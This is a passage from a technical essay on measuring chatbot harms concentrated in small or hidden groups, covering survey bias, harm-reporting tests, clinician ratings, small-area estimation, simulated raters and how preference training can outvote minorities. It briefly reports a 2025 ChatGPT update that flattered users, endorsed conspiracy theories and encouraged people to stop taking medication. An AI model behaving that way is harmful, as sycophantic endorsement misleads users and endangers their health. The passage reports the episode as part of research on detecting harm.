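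Such a skew biases an estimate of harm only if the overrepresented people judge differently. If graduates make up a share $s_C$ of the community sample and $s_P$ of the population, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the rates at which graduates and other members object, the error is

$$\text{bias} = (s_C - s_P)(h_1 - h_0).$$

If graduates and others differed by 25 points, the gap between the table's 47% and 14% would put the estimate about 8 points off. The result would still look very precise, because the usual formula for random samples gives a margin of error of only 0.6 points for 27,715 respondents. Weighting by education would remove the 8-point error only if the graduates who took part resembled those who did not.

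How researchers announce a survey can also bias it. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that the Transgender Survey's emphasis on injustice encouraged people to report bad experiences. A call for help finding harmful chatbot responses could have the same effect on raters. That wouldn't hurt detection, since a developer can examine each complaint, but it could considerably inflate an estimate of how common harm is.

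Henderson and colleagues recommend using community and probability samples together, because large community samples include enough people to study subgroups. A developer could ask a community which responses cause harm, then measure how common those objections are in a smaller probability sample.

### Reports from people who were harmed

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) contrasts surveys and focus groups, where participants answer when a researcher happens to ask, with letting anyone report a problem when it occurs. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal system for such reports in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. People describe specific experiences with one AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing a model. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no such public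 system in mainstream use for AI.

Users sometimes report harms informally on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem affected all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts. A harm to 0.5% of users might never attract that much attention.

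A reporting system can reach far more members than any panel. In the running case, if one in 10,000 of the roughly 1.8 million harmed members filed a report, the administrator would still receive 180 reports, more than enough to detect the harm.

The effect of harm reports depends partly on who runs the reporting system. A developer can change the model but can also ignore the reports, while an outside organization can apply public or legal pressure but knows little beyond what people tell it. Combining the reports also seems to matter. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to companies, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing the complaints together. The FairFare project combined drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies paid them, and its statistics led to legislation.

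### Testing for a pattern in the reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test of whether a group is overrepresented among reports. Let $\mu_0$ be the group's share of users and $\mu$ its share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor $\beta$, such as 2, and tests whether $\mu$ is greater than $\beta\mu_0$.

One version works like a series of bets that the group is overrepresented. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each report changes the amount:

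$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t(x_t - \beta\mu_0)\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the person reporting belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_t$ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts based on earlier reports. If the group's share of reports is no more than $\beta\mu_0$, the money is not expected to grow. The test flags the group when the money reaches the number of groups tested divided by the accepted risk of any false alarm. Because this threshold is valid at all times, the administrator can check after every report without raising that risk.

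Dai and colleagues tried the test on past reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of any false alarm. With $\beta = 2$, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, in May. Retrospective studies had identified the same groups. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and young men are not a rare group.

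In the running case, if everyone harmed were equally likely to report, members would account for 3.9% of reports about the response, which is 7.7 times their share of users. The table shows what happens if harmed members are less willing to report than other harmed users. The last column uses the settings of the vaccine example and assumes the highest stake throughout.

| Members' willingness to report, relative to others | Members' share of reports | Reports needed to flag the group |
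|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.9% | About 350 |
| Half | 2.0% | About 1,600 |
| One quarter | 1.0% | Almost never flagged |
| One eighth | 0.5% | Almost never flagged |

If harmed members are one eighth as likely to report as other harmed users, the group's share of reports equals its share of users, and the test can't detect the harm. This could easily happen in a hidden population, especially if the form asks people to state their membership. Some members may also not know they can report, or may not realize that the chatbot treated them differently from anyone else.

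Dai and colleagues point out that if two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test will flag the larger one sooner. The test would need only about a tenth as many reports as in the running case to flag a group of 5% with the same factor of 7.7.

The administrator also has to separate complaints about this kind of response from the rest. Suppose these complaints make up 1% of all reports, and members file the other 99% in proportion to their numbers. Members would then account for 0.53% of all reports, barely more than their 0.5% share of users. The vaccine test avoided this problem because the researchers had already selected the myocarditis reports. For an unknown harm, someone would first have to read the complaints or group them automatically.

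If members file at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful experience as the average user, a flag implies that their risk of harm is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. With $\beta = 2$ and $b = 1.25$, the risk is at least 1.6 times the average, while the true ratio in the running case is 7.7. Estimating the share of members harmed, 40% in that case, would require knowing how often harmed and unharmed members report, which can't be learned from the reports. The test also needs the group's share of all users, which may be only a guess for a hidden population.

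### Clinicians who judge on a group's behalf

Someone having a manic episode may be delighted when a chatbot praises a reckless plan. As a rater, that person could prefer the harmful response, so adding more such raters could make the model worse. They would probably not report the harm either, so Dai and colleagues' reporting proposal allows reports from friends and family. A developer can also consult clinicians, who can recognize some harms that patients do not feel at the time.

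OpenAI took this approach for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cited 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A developer would need to sample nearly 4,300 users at random for a 95% chance of including at least one with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

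These percentages are uncertain because conversations of this kind are rare. OpenAI warned that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged only 0.035% of unaffected users, half of the users in the 0.07% figure would be false positives. Missed cases would lower the percentages.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, advised OpenAI and rated the safety of different models' answers. In a comparison of more than 1,800 responses, they judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI also consulted outside experts on its guides to good and bad responses, which it used to train the model. The clinicians therefore had much more influence than STELA's participants or the typical person who files a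 complaint.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgments about whether a response was desirable. How good that is depends on the share of responses they considered undesirable, which OpenAI did not publish. If they considered half undesirable, two clinicians answering at random in that proportion would agree 50% of the time, and the reported figures would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, random agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. In either case, a single clinician's verdict is weak evidence that a response is safe.

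Agreement among clinicians also can't show whether patients would agree. Clinicians might all approve a referral to a crisis line that some patients would find cold or frightening. OpenAI's account includes no ratings from people who had lived through such episodes, and its results measure how well the model met OpenAI's standard, not what happened to users afterwards. There is reason to expect clinicians and patients to differ, since in the DIVE project's image data trained experts passed many images that a more diverse set of raters considered unsafe.

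Clinicians also have a selective view of the group. They mostly meet people who sought treatment or were brought to it by someone else, so their impression of how common a harm is may be no more representative than one drawn from a support forum. Advocates have a similar problem if they hear mainly from people who contact their organization. Both can be very useful for detecting harms, but their experience alone can't provide a reliable estimate of how often those harms occur.

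A developer could test how well its experts stand in for members of a rare group. For psychosis, the test could use people who have recovered, since they can often recognize a danger they couldn't see during an episode. Clinicians could predict what share of recovered patients would object to each of 50 responses, and about 100 recovered patients could then judge the same responses. If the predictions were off by 20 percentage points for some kinds of response, the developer would know to keep asking recovered patients about those.

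## Small-area estimation: inferring a small group's judgments from a model

Checking clinicians' predictions against patients takes about 100 patients, and a developer may have only five. Small-area estimation is a family of methods that estimate a value for a group with few observations by using a statistical model to borrow information from other groups. The "areas" were originally places, such as towns with a handful of people in a national survey, but the same calculation works for groups of raters. Borrowing helps most when a group resembles others in ways the model can capture. A concentrated harm is difficult to estimate this way because the affected group differs from everyone else on the question the developer is asking.

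### Averaging a group's answers with a prediction

Fay and Herriot published the best-known method in 1979. They wanted to estimate income per person in small places, and they supplemented the survey with housing data and tax records, as *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) recounts. Their estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = g \times \text{group's own average} + (1-g) \times \text{prediction}, \qquad g = \frac{A}{A + D}.$$

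The prediction comes from a regression fitted to all the groups. $A$ is the between-group variance, which measures how far groups' true values typically lie from their predictions. $D$ is the sampling variance of the group's own average. In this method, called partial pooling, a group with many members has a small $D$, so $g$ is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the group's own average. A group with few members gets an estimate close to the prediction.

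Suppose that in the running case the regression predicts a 5% rate of objection, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points, so $A = 0.1^2 = 0.01$. The developer has five members, and two of them object. Then $D = 0.4 \times 0.6 / 5 = 0.048$, $g$ is about 0.17, and the estimate is

$$0.17 \times 0.40 + 0.83 \times 0.05 \approx 0.11.$$

With 96 members who also average 40%, $g$ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 33%. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed variation between groups.

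| Members | Estimate if groups vary by 5 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| 20 | 11% | 21% | 32% |
| 96 | 23% | 33% | 38% |
| 400 | 33% | 38% | 39% |

Developers normally estimate that variation from the groups themselves, which makes the estimate even less accurate when only one group is harmed. If 99 groups object at exactly 5% and one objects at 40%, the standard deviation across groups is only 3.5 points. The estimate for the harmed group then falls to about 17%, even if it has 96 members.

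Statisticians accept this distortion because pooling reduces the overall error across groups. For groups with the same variances as the five-member example, the typical error falls from 22 points to 9. But the prediction alone would have a typical error of 10, so almost all of the improvement comes from using the prediction in place of the members' judgments. For the group in the running case, however, pooling increases the typical error from 22 points to 29 with five members, and from 5 to 8 with 96.

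The usual margin of error is too small to show how far off the estimate is. With five members, the 95% interval around the estimate of 11% reaches only to about 29%, well below the true 40%. The calculation assumes that only about one group in 2,000 is 35 points away from its prediction. A developer who read only the pooled estimate would think it was precise and conclude that the harm was modest.

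If none of the five members objects, which happens 8% of the time, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero. Then $g$ equals 1, and the estimate is 0% with no uncertainty. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) reports variances that were missing, zero or close to zero for 12 of 300 areas. Its remedy was to give each of these areas a "phantom" cluster of respondents with the same rate as the larger region around it. The equivalent for raters would be to add invented group members who object at the same rate as the wider population.

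### Predictors of the harm

The estimate improves greatly if the regression includes a variable that predicts the harm. If the prediction for the group were 35% instead of 5%, the estimate from the same five members would be 36%. The variable might be the rate of objection in a larger group with a related condition, or the share of patients whom clinicians expect to object. The developer has to learn how well it predicts objections from groups or responses that already have plenty of ratings.

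A poor predictor can also produce a false sign of harm. If the regression predicts that 35% of the group will object and only one of 20 members does, the pooled estimate is 11%, about twice the members' own rate of 5%. The developer should therefore report the members' own rate next to the pooled estimate. A large gap is a reason to recruit more members.

Another remedy changes the assumption about how groups vary. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, point out that the standard method shrinks a truly unusual area and a merely noisy one by the same proportion if their sampling variances are equal. They study an alternative called the horseshoe prior, which assumes that most groups lie very close to their predictions and a few lie far away. For a group with average $y$ and prediction $m$, when the two are many standard errors apart, the estimate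 is approximately

$$y - \frac{2D}{y - m}.$$

With 96 members in the running case, this gives about 39% instead of 33%. It doesn't fix the estimate from the five-member sample, where the group's average is only 1.6 standard errors from the prediction and could easily be due to chance. In data on lip cancer in Scottish districts, ordinary smoothing between neighbors predicted left-out districts best, while the horseshoe picked out the exceptional districts that smoothing suppressed. Developers looking for concentrated harm would usually care more about finding the exceptions.

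### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, applies partial pooling to individual answers and then corrects for who took part. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in states or constituencies from national polls. A developer would begin by fitting a model such as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + a_{\text{age}} + b_{\text{gender}} + c_{\text{group}},$$

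where $p$ is the chance that a rater objects, $\alpha$ is a common starting point, and the other terms are adjustments for the rater's characteristics. The model is "multilevel" because it also estimates how much the adjustments of each kind vary, and pulls poorly measured ones toward the average. The DICES analysis of chatbot safety ratings used a model of this type.

The developer next divides the population into cells, such as women under 30 who belong to the group, and uses the model to predict a rate $y_c$ for each cell $c$. Even a cell with no raters gets a prediction from its age, gender and group adjustments. Poststratification then combines the cells:

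$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the cell's share of the population whose rate the developer wants.

For example, suppose half of the group is under 30, and the model predicts that 50% of the younger members and 30% of the older ones object. If 80% of the members who took part were under 30, their unadjusted average would be about 46%. Weighting the two predictions equally gives the correct 40%, but the developer has to know that half of the group is under 30. A developer who assumed that the sample's age mix matched the group's would still estimate about 46%.

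When MRP uses several characteristics, it requires the number of people with each combination of them. Marbach's *Bounding MrP* (2026) explains that these counts are often missing even for ordinary populations, because privacy rules restrict detailed census tables and censuses rarely ask about the strongest predictors of opinion. Researchers often estimate the counts by assuming that the characteristics are unrelated or by taking their correlations from a survey. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that are consistent with the published totals.

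Suppose half of a group are women and 30% are under 25, but nobody knows how many are both. Young women could make up anywhere from 0% to 30% of the group. If 80% of them object and 30% of all other members do, the group's rate lies between 30% and 45%. Assuming that age and gender are unrelated gives an estimate of 37.5%, which could be off by as much as 7.5 points in either direction.

Censuses rarely ask about membership in hidden populations, so even the separate totals are usually unavailable. A developer can still fit the multilevel model but can't correct for which members took part. The developer could leave membership out and use only demographics the census records, but the estimates would then describe the average person of a given age and gender and would no longer show the group's 40%.

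### HUMAINE

The most detailed use of these methods to compare language models is HUMAINE, an evaluation by the panel company Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how it collected judgments on 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and wrote to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five dimensions: task performance, communication style, fluidity, "trust, ethics and safety", and overall preference.

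Prolific recruited by 22 overlapping strata, defined within each country by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The analysis pools everyone. A rater's preference for language model $i$ over language model $j$ depends on

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j\right), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}.$$

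Here $\theta_i$ is the language model's general skill, and each $u_i$ shows how much better or worse it does with the rater's age group, ethnic group or political group. The chances of a win for $i$, a tie and a win for $j$ are in the proportions

$$e^{\eta} : \nu : e^{-\eta},$$

where $\nu$ measures how readily people declare ties on that dimension. This extends the Bradley–Terry model, which has no place for ties.

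The $u$ terms produce the partial pooling. Each axis, such as ethnicity, has one scale factor for how much its groups differ on a given dimension. The factor's prior has a mean of 1/12, which keeps the estimated differences small unless the data support larger ones. If most ethnic groups agree, the factor stays small, and the estimates for a single group with unusual preferences move toward those of the other groups.

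The ranking for the whole population averages the group adjustments with census weights $w$:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum w^{\text{age}}u_i^{\text{age}} + \sum w^{\text{eth}}u_i^{\text{eth}} + \sum w^{\text{pol}}u_i^{\text{pol}}\right).$$

This needs only the share of people in each age, ethnic and political group, not the number in every combination of these groups. Marbach notes a proof that these separate shares are enough when a model only adds its effects together. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, although neither country's census includes a question about party support.

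Language models' rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Small differences could account for some of this variation, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

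Participants rated 65% of the comparisons as ties on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% as ties when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe or that open-ended conversations rarely reveal differences in safety. The second explanation seems likely to account for many of the ties, because more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information on a topic the participant had picked. Petrova and colleagues recommend judging safety with scenarios designed for that purpose.

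HUMAINE's groups are much larger than the one in the running case, with at least 1,848 comparisons from every stratum. If the running case's group made up 0.5% of HUMAINE's participants, it would have about 117 members, each making roughly one comparison. Each language model would appear in about eight of those comparisons, and at the overall tie rate only about three of the eight would produce a winner on safety. A separate adjustment for the group would therefore depend mostly on data pooled from other participants.

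The equations also contain no terms for combinations of traits. Suppose a fifth of people are young, a tenth belong to an ethnic minority, and the two traits are unrelated. If 40% of young minority members find a response harmful, against 5% of everyone else, a simple additive model of percentages puts the rate for young minority members at about 15%. It also overestimates the rates for older members of the minority and young people outside it, and adding more raters will not correct these errors.

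All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of demographically sorted panel that their findings support using. They published the dataset, so others can check the analysis. But others can't use it to study traits that Prolific did not record, or to learn how people who never join such panels would have judged the models.

### Tests where the truth is known

Small-area estimates are hard to check because they are used when the data needed to check them are missing. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, avoided this problem by treating a full Korean media-use survey of 8,675 people as the truth. Kim drew small samples from it and tried to recover the share of people in each of 14 age-and-sex segments who used services such as YouTube. The table gives the errors in percentage points, averaged over 200 samples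 of each size.

| Method | Error with 50 people | Error with 800 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each segment's own average | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| MRP, for segments left out of the sample | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Each segment's own average, worst segment | 78.2 | 27.1 |
| MRP, worst segment | 38.9 | 19.5 |

With 100 people, MRP was about as accurate as direct averages from 384. It also did better in the worst segment, which is encouraging for unusual groups. But an error of nearly 20 points with 800 people could still hide a serious harm. The conditions were also favorable, because even the smallest segments were several times larger than 0.5% of the sample, and MRP could use each person's age and sex to predict media use.

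MRP's margins of error were too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 86% of cases with samples of 50 people. This fell to 82% with samples of 800, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the model's bias. For rates closest to 0% or 100%, intervals from samples of 100 people contained the true value in only 68% of cases. Many harms have rates that extreme among most groups, like the 5% in the running case.

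Polling studies have found similar results. Kim cites a 2013 test by Buttice and Highton across 89 political issues, in which MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. Marbach tested estimates against Swiss referendums, whose results are known for every canton. Estimates that used additional population totals, including parties' vote shares, were often more accurate than MRP estimates based on detailed census counts alone.

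Public health agencies use these methods when they can't survey every district. *Model-based small area estimation methods and precise district-level HIV prevalence estimates* (Ouma, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) applied the Fay–Herriot method to 70 districts of Uganda, with infection rates at antenatal clinics as the predictor. In Nwoya, a district with 44 people in the survey, the direct estimate was 12.7%, with an interval of 0% to 100%. The model gave 6.2%, with an interval of 3.4% to 9.1%. In Mbale, with 874 people in the survey, the two estimates were almost the same, at 5.4% and 5.1%.

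Across the districts, the Fay–Herriot model reduced the estimated error by about a third. But Ouma and colleagues compared its results with the direct estimates, not with known true values. The 44 people in the survey are too few to show whether the model corrected a fluke in Nwoya or halved the figure for a district with an unusually severe epidemic.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes model-based health estimates for places as small as a neighborhood. According to CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs*, each estimate depends mainly on the area's demographics. A town's smoking estimate might therefore barely change after an effective anti-smoking campaign. The State of Oregon's *Local Level Data* warns against using these figures to judge local programs or track local changes, and recommends direct survey data whenever possible. The same warning applies to a developer who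 wants to know whether a change to a chatbot has protected a small group.

### Predicting the ratings of a targeted group

Machine learning researchers have used the same basic idea to predict what members of a group would say about a particular text. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for offensive comments. One language model identified the group a comment targeted. Another predicted each rater's score from the comment, the rater's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online. The system then averaged the predicted scores of raters who belonged to the targeted group.

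On a scale from 0 to 4, the system predicted a targeted group's mean rating with an average error of 0.59, which is 22% lower than the 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Three facts about a rater (race, social media use, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem) predicted individual ratings about as well as the full set of demographic questions. A developer could therefore ask fewer intrusive questions, but the answers wouldn't reveal who belongs to a hidden group.

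Accuracy varied widely between groups. Errors on individual ratings were below 0.66 for Native American and nonbinary raters but above 1.24 for transgender raters, among the highest for any group. The system also has to identify the groups a comment targets, and it did so exactly for only 58 of 100 comments. This step suits insults, which usually name their target. Advice on cutting calories doesn't name a target, so a system that searches the text for one would probably miss the people the advice endangers.

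Fleisig and colleagues call such modeling "no substitute for adequate representation" in data collection. They suggest using it to find texts that a developer should ask more members of a community to rate. This is a good use of an imperfect prediction, because flagging a text by mistake only adds a few extra ratings.

### Language models asked to answer as group members

Developers can also skip human ratings and tell a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. This costs almost nothing and can be used for any group one can describe. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this method on 23 openly available models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of online comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The researchers compared the spread of each model's ratings with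 the spread among real raters from the same group, using 971 raters in all.

Without any profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated raters. Adding a profile brought the ratings of base models, which have only learned to predict text, closer to those of every racial, gender and educational group tested. When models had been further trained to follow instructions, as most chatbots are, profiles brought their ratings closer to those of White people and men but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. This loss of agreement was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, and greater still when the profile combined race and gender to describe a Black woman. Larger models responded no better to the profiles than smaller ones.

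The instruction-following models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. The next table compares, in points on a 100-point scale, how far each group's real ratings were from the average rater's with how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group and task | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +5.2 | +8.0 |
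| Women, offensiveness | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Asian raters, offensiveness | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −2.7 | +2.9 |

Each text had only about six raters, so a group's real ratings of a given text often came from one or two people. More importantly for rare groups, Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories with too few raters for a stable comparison. Developers are most tempted to simulate a group's ratings when human ratings are scarce, but they then have too few to check the simulation.

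In other tests, models tended to give the same view whoever they were meant to represent. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave three models the demographic profiles of 100 real people and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. On half of the questions, the arguments the models generated supported a single view regardless of the profile. The study used GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 but no reasoning models, so newer systems may do better.

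Instead of describing a group in a prompt, researchers can train a model on the group's own words or answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with a model trained on Reddit posts from ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The trained model came closer to real people's answers on individual questions. Neither method reproduced the correlations between answers to different questions, such as between supporting one policy and opposing another. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains on survey answers from each subgroup instead, but a rare group usually has few of them.

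*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, reports the most favorable recent result, which is for whole countries. Its method has a language model generate several viewpoints for each demographic group in a country, then averages the predicted answers. Compared with an earlier method based on broad communities, this reduced the distance from real national opinion by 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model and the questions. The method calculates each group's size by assuming that traits such as religion and education are unrelated. It also has a language model remove combinations of traits that seem implausible, which could exclude a small but real group.

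Accuracy for a country is weak evidence of accuracy for a small group within it. Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that errors can cancel in a population average while distorting the differences between subgroups. Even without cancellation, a simulation in the running case could miss the harm completely and still get the overall rate almost right.

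### Combining simulated and human answers

Simulated answers can still be useful if human answers determine how much weight they get. Kim tested this on segments with no respondents, using answers language models had generated for invented Koreans. When the simulated rate was the starting estimate for a missing segment, the error stayed at about 14.4 points however many people from other segments took part, because no data from the segment could correct it. Kim also entered the simulated rates as a predictor in MRP, so that human answers from other segments determined their weight. With 50 respondents, this reduced the error from 11.1 points to 8.3 for one of the two language models.

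Kim devised the predictor version after seeing the main results, so it needs a new test. The simulation's source also contained no one younger than 19, and its simulated teenagers answered more like real 19-year-olds than like the survey's 10-to-19 age group. A model that has learned about eating disorders mainly from clinical writing might similarly generate patients in treatment when a developer asks for people who recovered on their own.

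A second approach uses human answers to correct the average error in the predictions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, take a large file of people whose characteristics are on record and a smaller survey of people who also answered the question:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction in the large file} + \text{average of (answer − prediction) in the survey}.$$

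If a language model predicts that 15% of the group will object, but 40% of 96 randomly chosen members do, the correction is 25 percentage points. This brings the estimate to 40%. Unlike partial pooling, this method does not pull the estimate toward a mistaken prediction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also uses a small set of human responses to correct simulated ones.

The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they help distinguish members who object from those who don't. If they explain a share $R^2$ of the variation between people, and the large file is big enough, $n$ human answers give about as much precision as $n/(1-R^2)$ answers would without the predictions. Across 83 questions from two US surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7% to 12% from models trained on survey data, and smaller gains from language models. At best, 96 members would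 count as about 108.

For five members to give an estimate as precise as 96 would, the predictions would have to explain about 95% of the variation. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at 15. The best models explained only about 23% of the variation in material hardship. At that level, five members would give an estimate as precise as six or seven would. The method also needs a large file that represents the group's members, and no such file exists for a hidden population.

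## What happens between a rating and the trained model

A developer can know how many members of a group a response harms and still train a model that gives that response. The members' judgments reach the model through preference data, where they may have no effect. Raters can't reject a harm if no prompt elicits it or if every candidate response contains it. Training also pools all raters' choices, so the majority can outvote a small group even when nearly all its members agree.

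### What raters see

Suppose a share $f$ of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question contain dangerous advice on cutting calories. A rater who compares $k$ answers drawn independently from that chatbot can reject the advice only if some of the answers contain it and others don't. The chance of such a mixed set is

$$1 - f^k - (1-f)^k.$$

If 95% of answers contain the advice, only 9.5% of pairs and 18.5% of sets of four include answers both with and without it. At 99%, only 3.9% of sets of four do. Comparisons are therefore least informative about a harm that appears in nearly every answer.

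Irrelevant prompts waste even more of the members' work. If 96 members of the group each compared 50 sets of four answers, and 1% of the prompts concerned dieting, only 48 of the 4,800 comparisons would be relevant. About nine of those would include both safe and harmful answers. If the developer chose only relevant prompts and put one safe answer in each set, nearly all 4,800 comparisons could reveal the harm.

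Members of a rare group can write relevant prompts themselves, as raters did for PRISM and for part of Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset. But Zhang and colleagues had a language model write Community Alignment's prompts for comparing raters, and instructed it to avoid subjects including mental and physical health, hate speech, politics and civil rights. The part of the dataset best suited to showing disagreement therefore leaves out many of the subjects on which concentrated harm is most likely.

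### Candidate responses that share the same values

Before collecting that dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard candidate responses give raters a real choice. YouGov's 15,000 respondents chose among four answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had selected one answer for each of two opposing values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. Most prompts concerned either the contrast between traditional and secular-rational values or the contrast between self-expression and "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

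People's choices varied widely within each country but differed little between countries. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

That 41% excludes every time someone picked the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Many people were evidently content with the kind of answer models already give. Even with those choices included, a significant share of people in each country leaned toward survival values.

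Averaged across models, a set of four independently generated answers included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help. All four of GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" began with "Of course!"

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together and to "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

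To test whether the candidates affect training, the team took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always favored one value. They trained two Llama models on the judge's choices using four methods, and the same judge then compared each trained model with the original. A win rate of 50% means training changed nothing the judge could detect. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs without a reward model.

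| Value the judge favored | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

A single judge with a consistent preference made every choice in this experiment, so no majority outvoted anyone. Varied candidate answers did better in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model toward survival values with examples in its prompt. Even a group that supplied all of a developer's ratings could therefore fail to change the model much if the candidate answers were too alike.

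The experiment concerned broad differences in values, not harms to rare groups. Asking for diverse values might produce a religious answer and a secular one that both contain the same dangerous dieting advice. A developer who suspects a harm can request an answer without it. If the developer doesn't know about the harm, members of the group would have to describe what is wrong or write a better answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they tested the remedy on only two contrasts in values.

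### How a majority outvotes the group

Suppose now that the prompts are relevant and the candidates differ. Of the raters outside the group, 60% prefer response A, while 95% of the group prefer B. If the group supplies a share $s$ of the comparisons, the pooled preference for A is

$$0.60(1-s) + 0.05s = 0.60 - 0.55s.$$

If the group supplies 0.5% of the comparisons, it lowers A's share of choices from 60% to 59.7%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices, A's lead in the reward model shrinks from 0.405 to 0.394. The order reverses only if the group supplies more than $0.10/0.55$, or about 18%, of the comparisons. With 96 members among 1,000 raters, as in the earlier example, A would still be ahead, at 54.7%.

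The next table shows how the requirement depends on the majority. The last column gives the weight each of the group's comparisons would need if the group supplied only 0.5% of all comparisons.

| Majority's preference for A | Share of comparisons the group needs | Weight needed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 4 |
| 55% | 10% | 22 |
| 60% | 18% | 44 |
| 70% | 31% | 88 |
| 80% | 40% | 133 |

A less united group must supply a larger share of the comparisons. In the running case, if everyone who finds the response harmful chooses the alternative, and everyone else prefers the harmful response 60% of the time, the group must supply a third of the comparisons.

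Training the main model can then turn a modest majority into near-uniformity. In theory, the best model under the usual penalty for departing from its starting point multiplies the original odds of A against B by

$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta},$$

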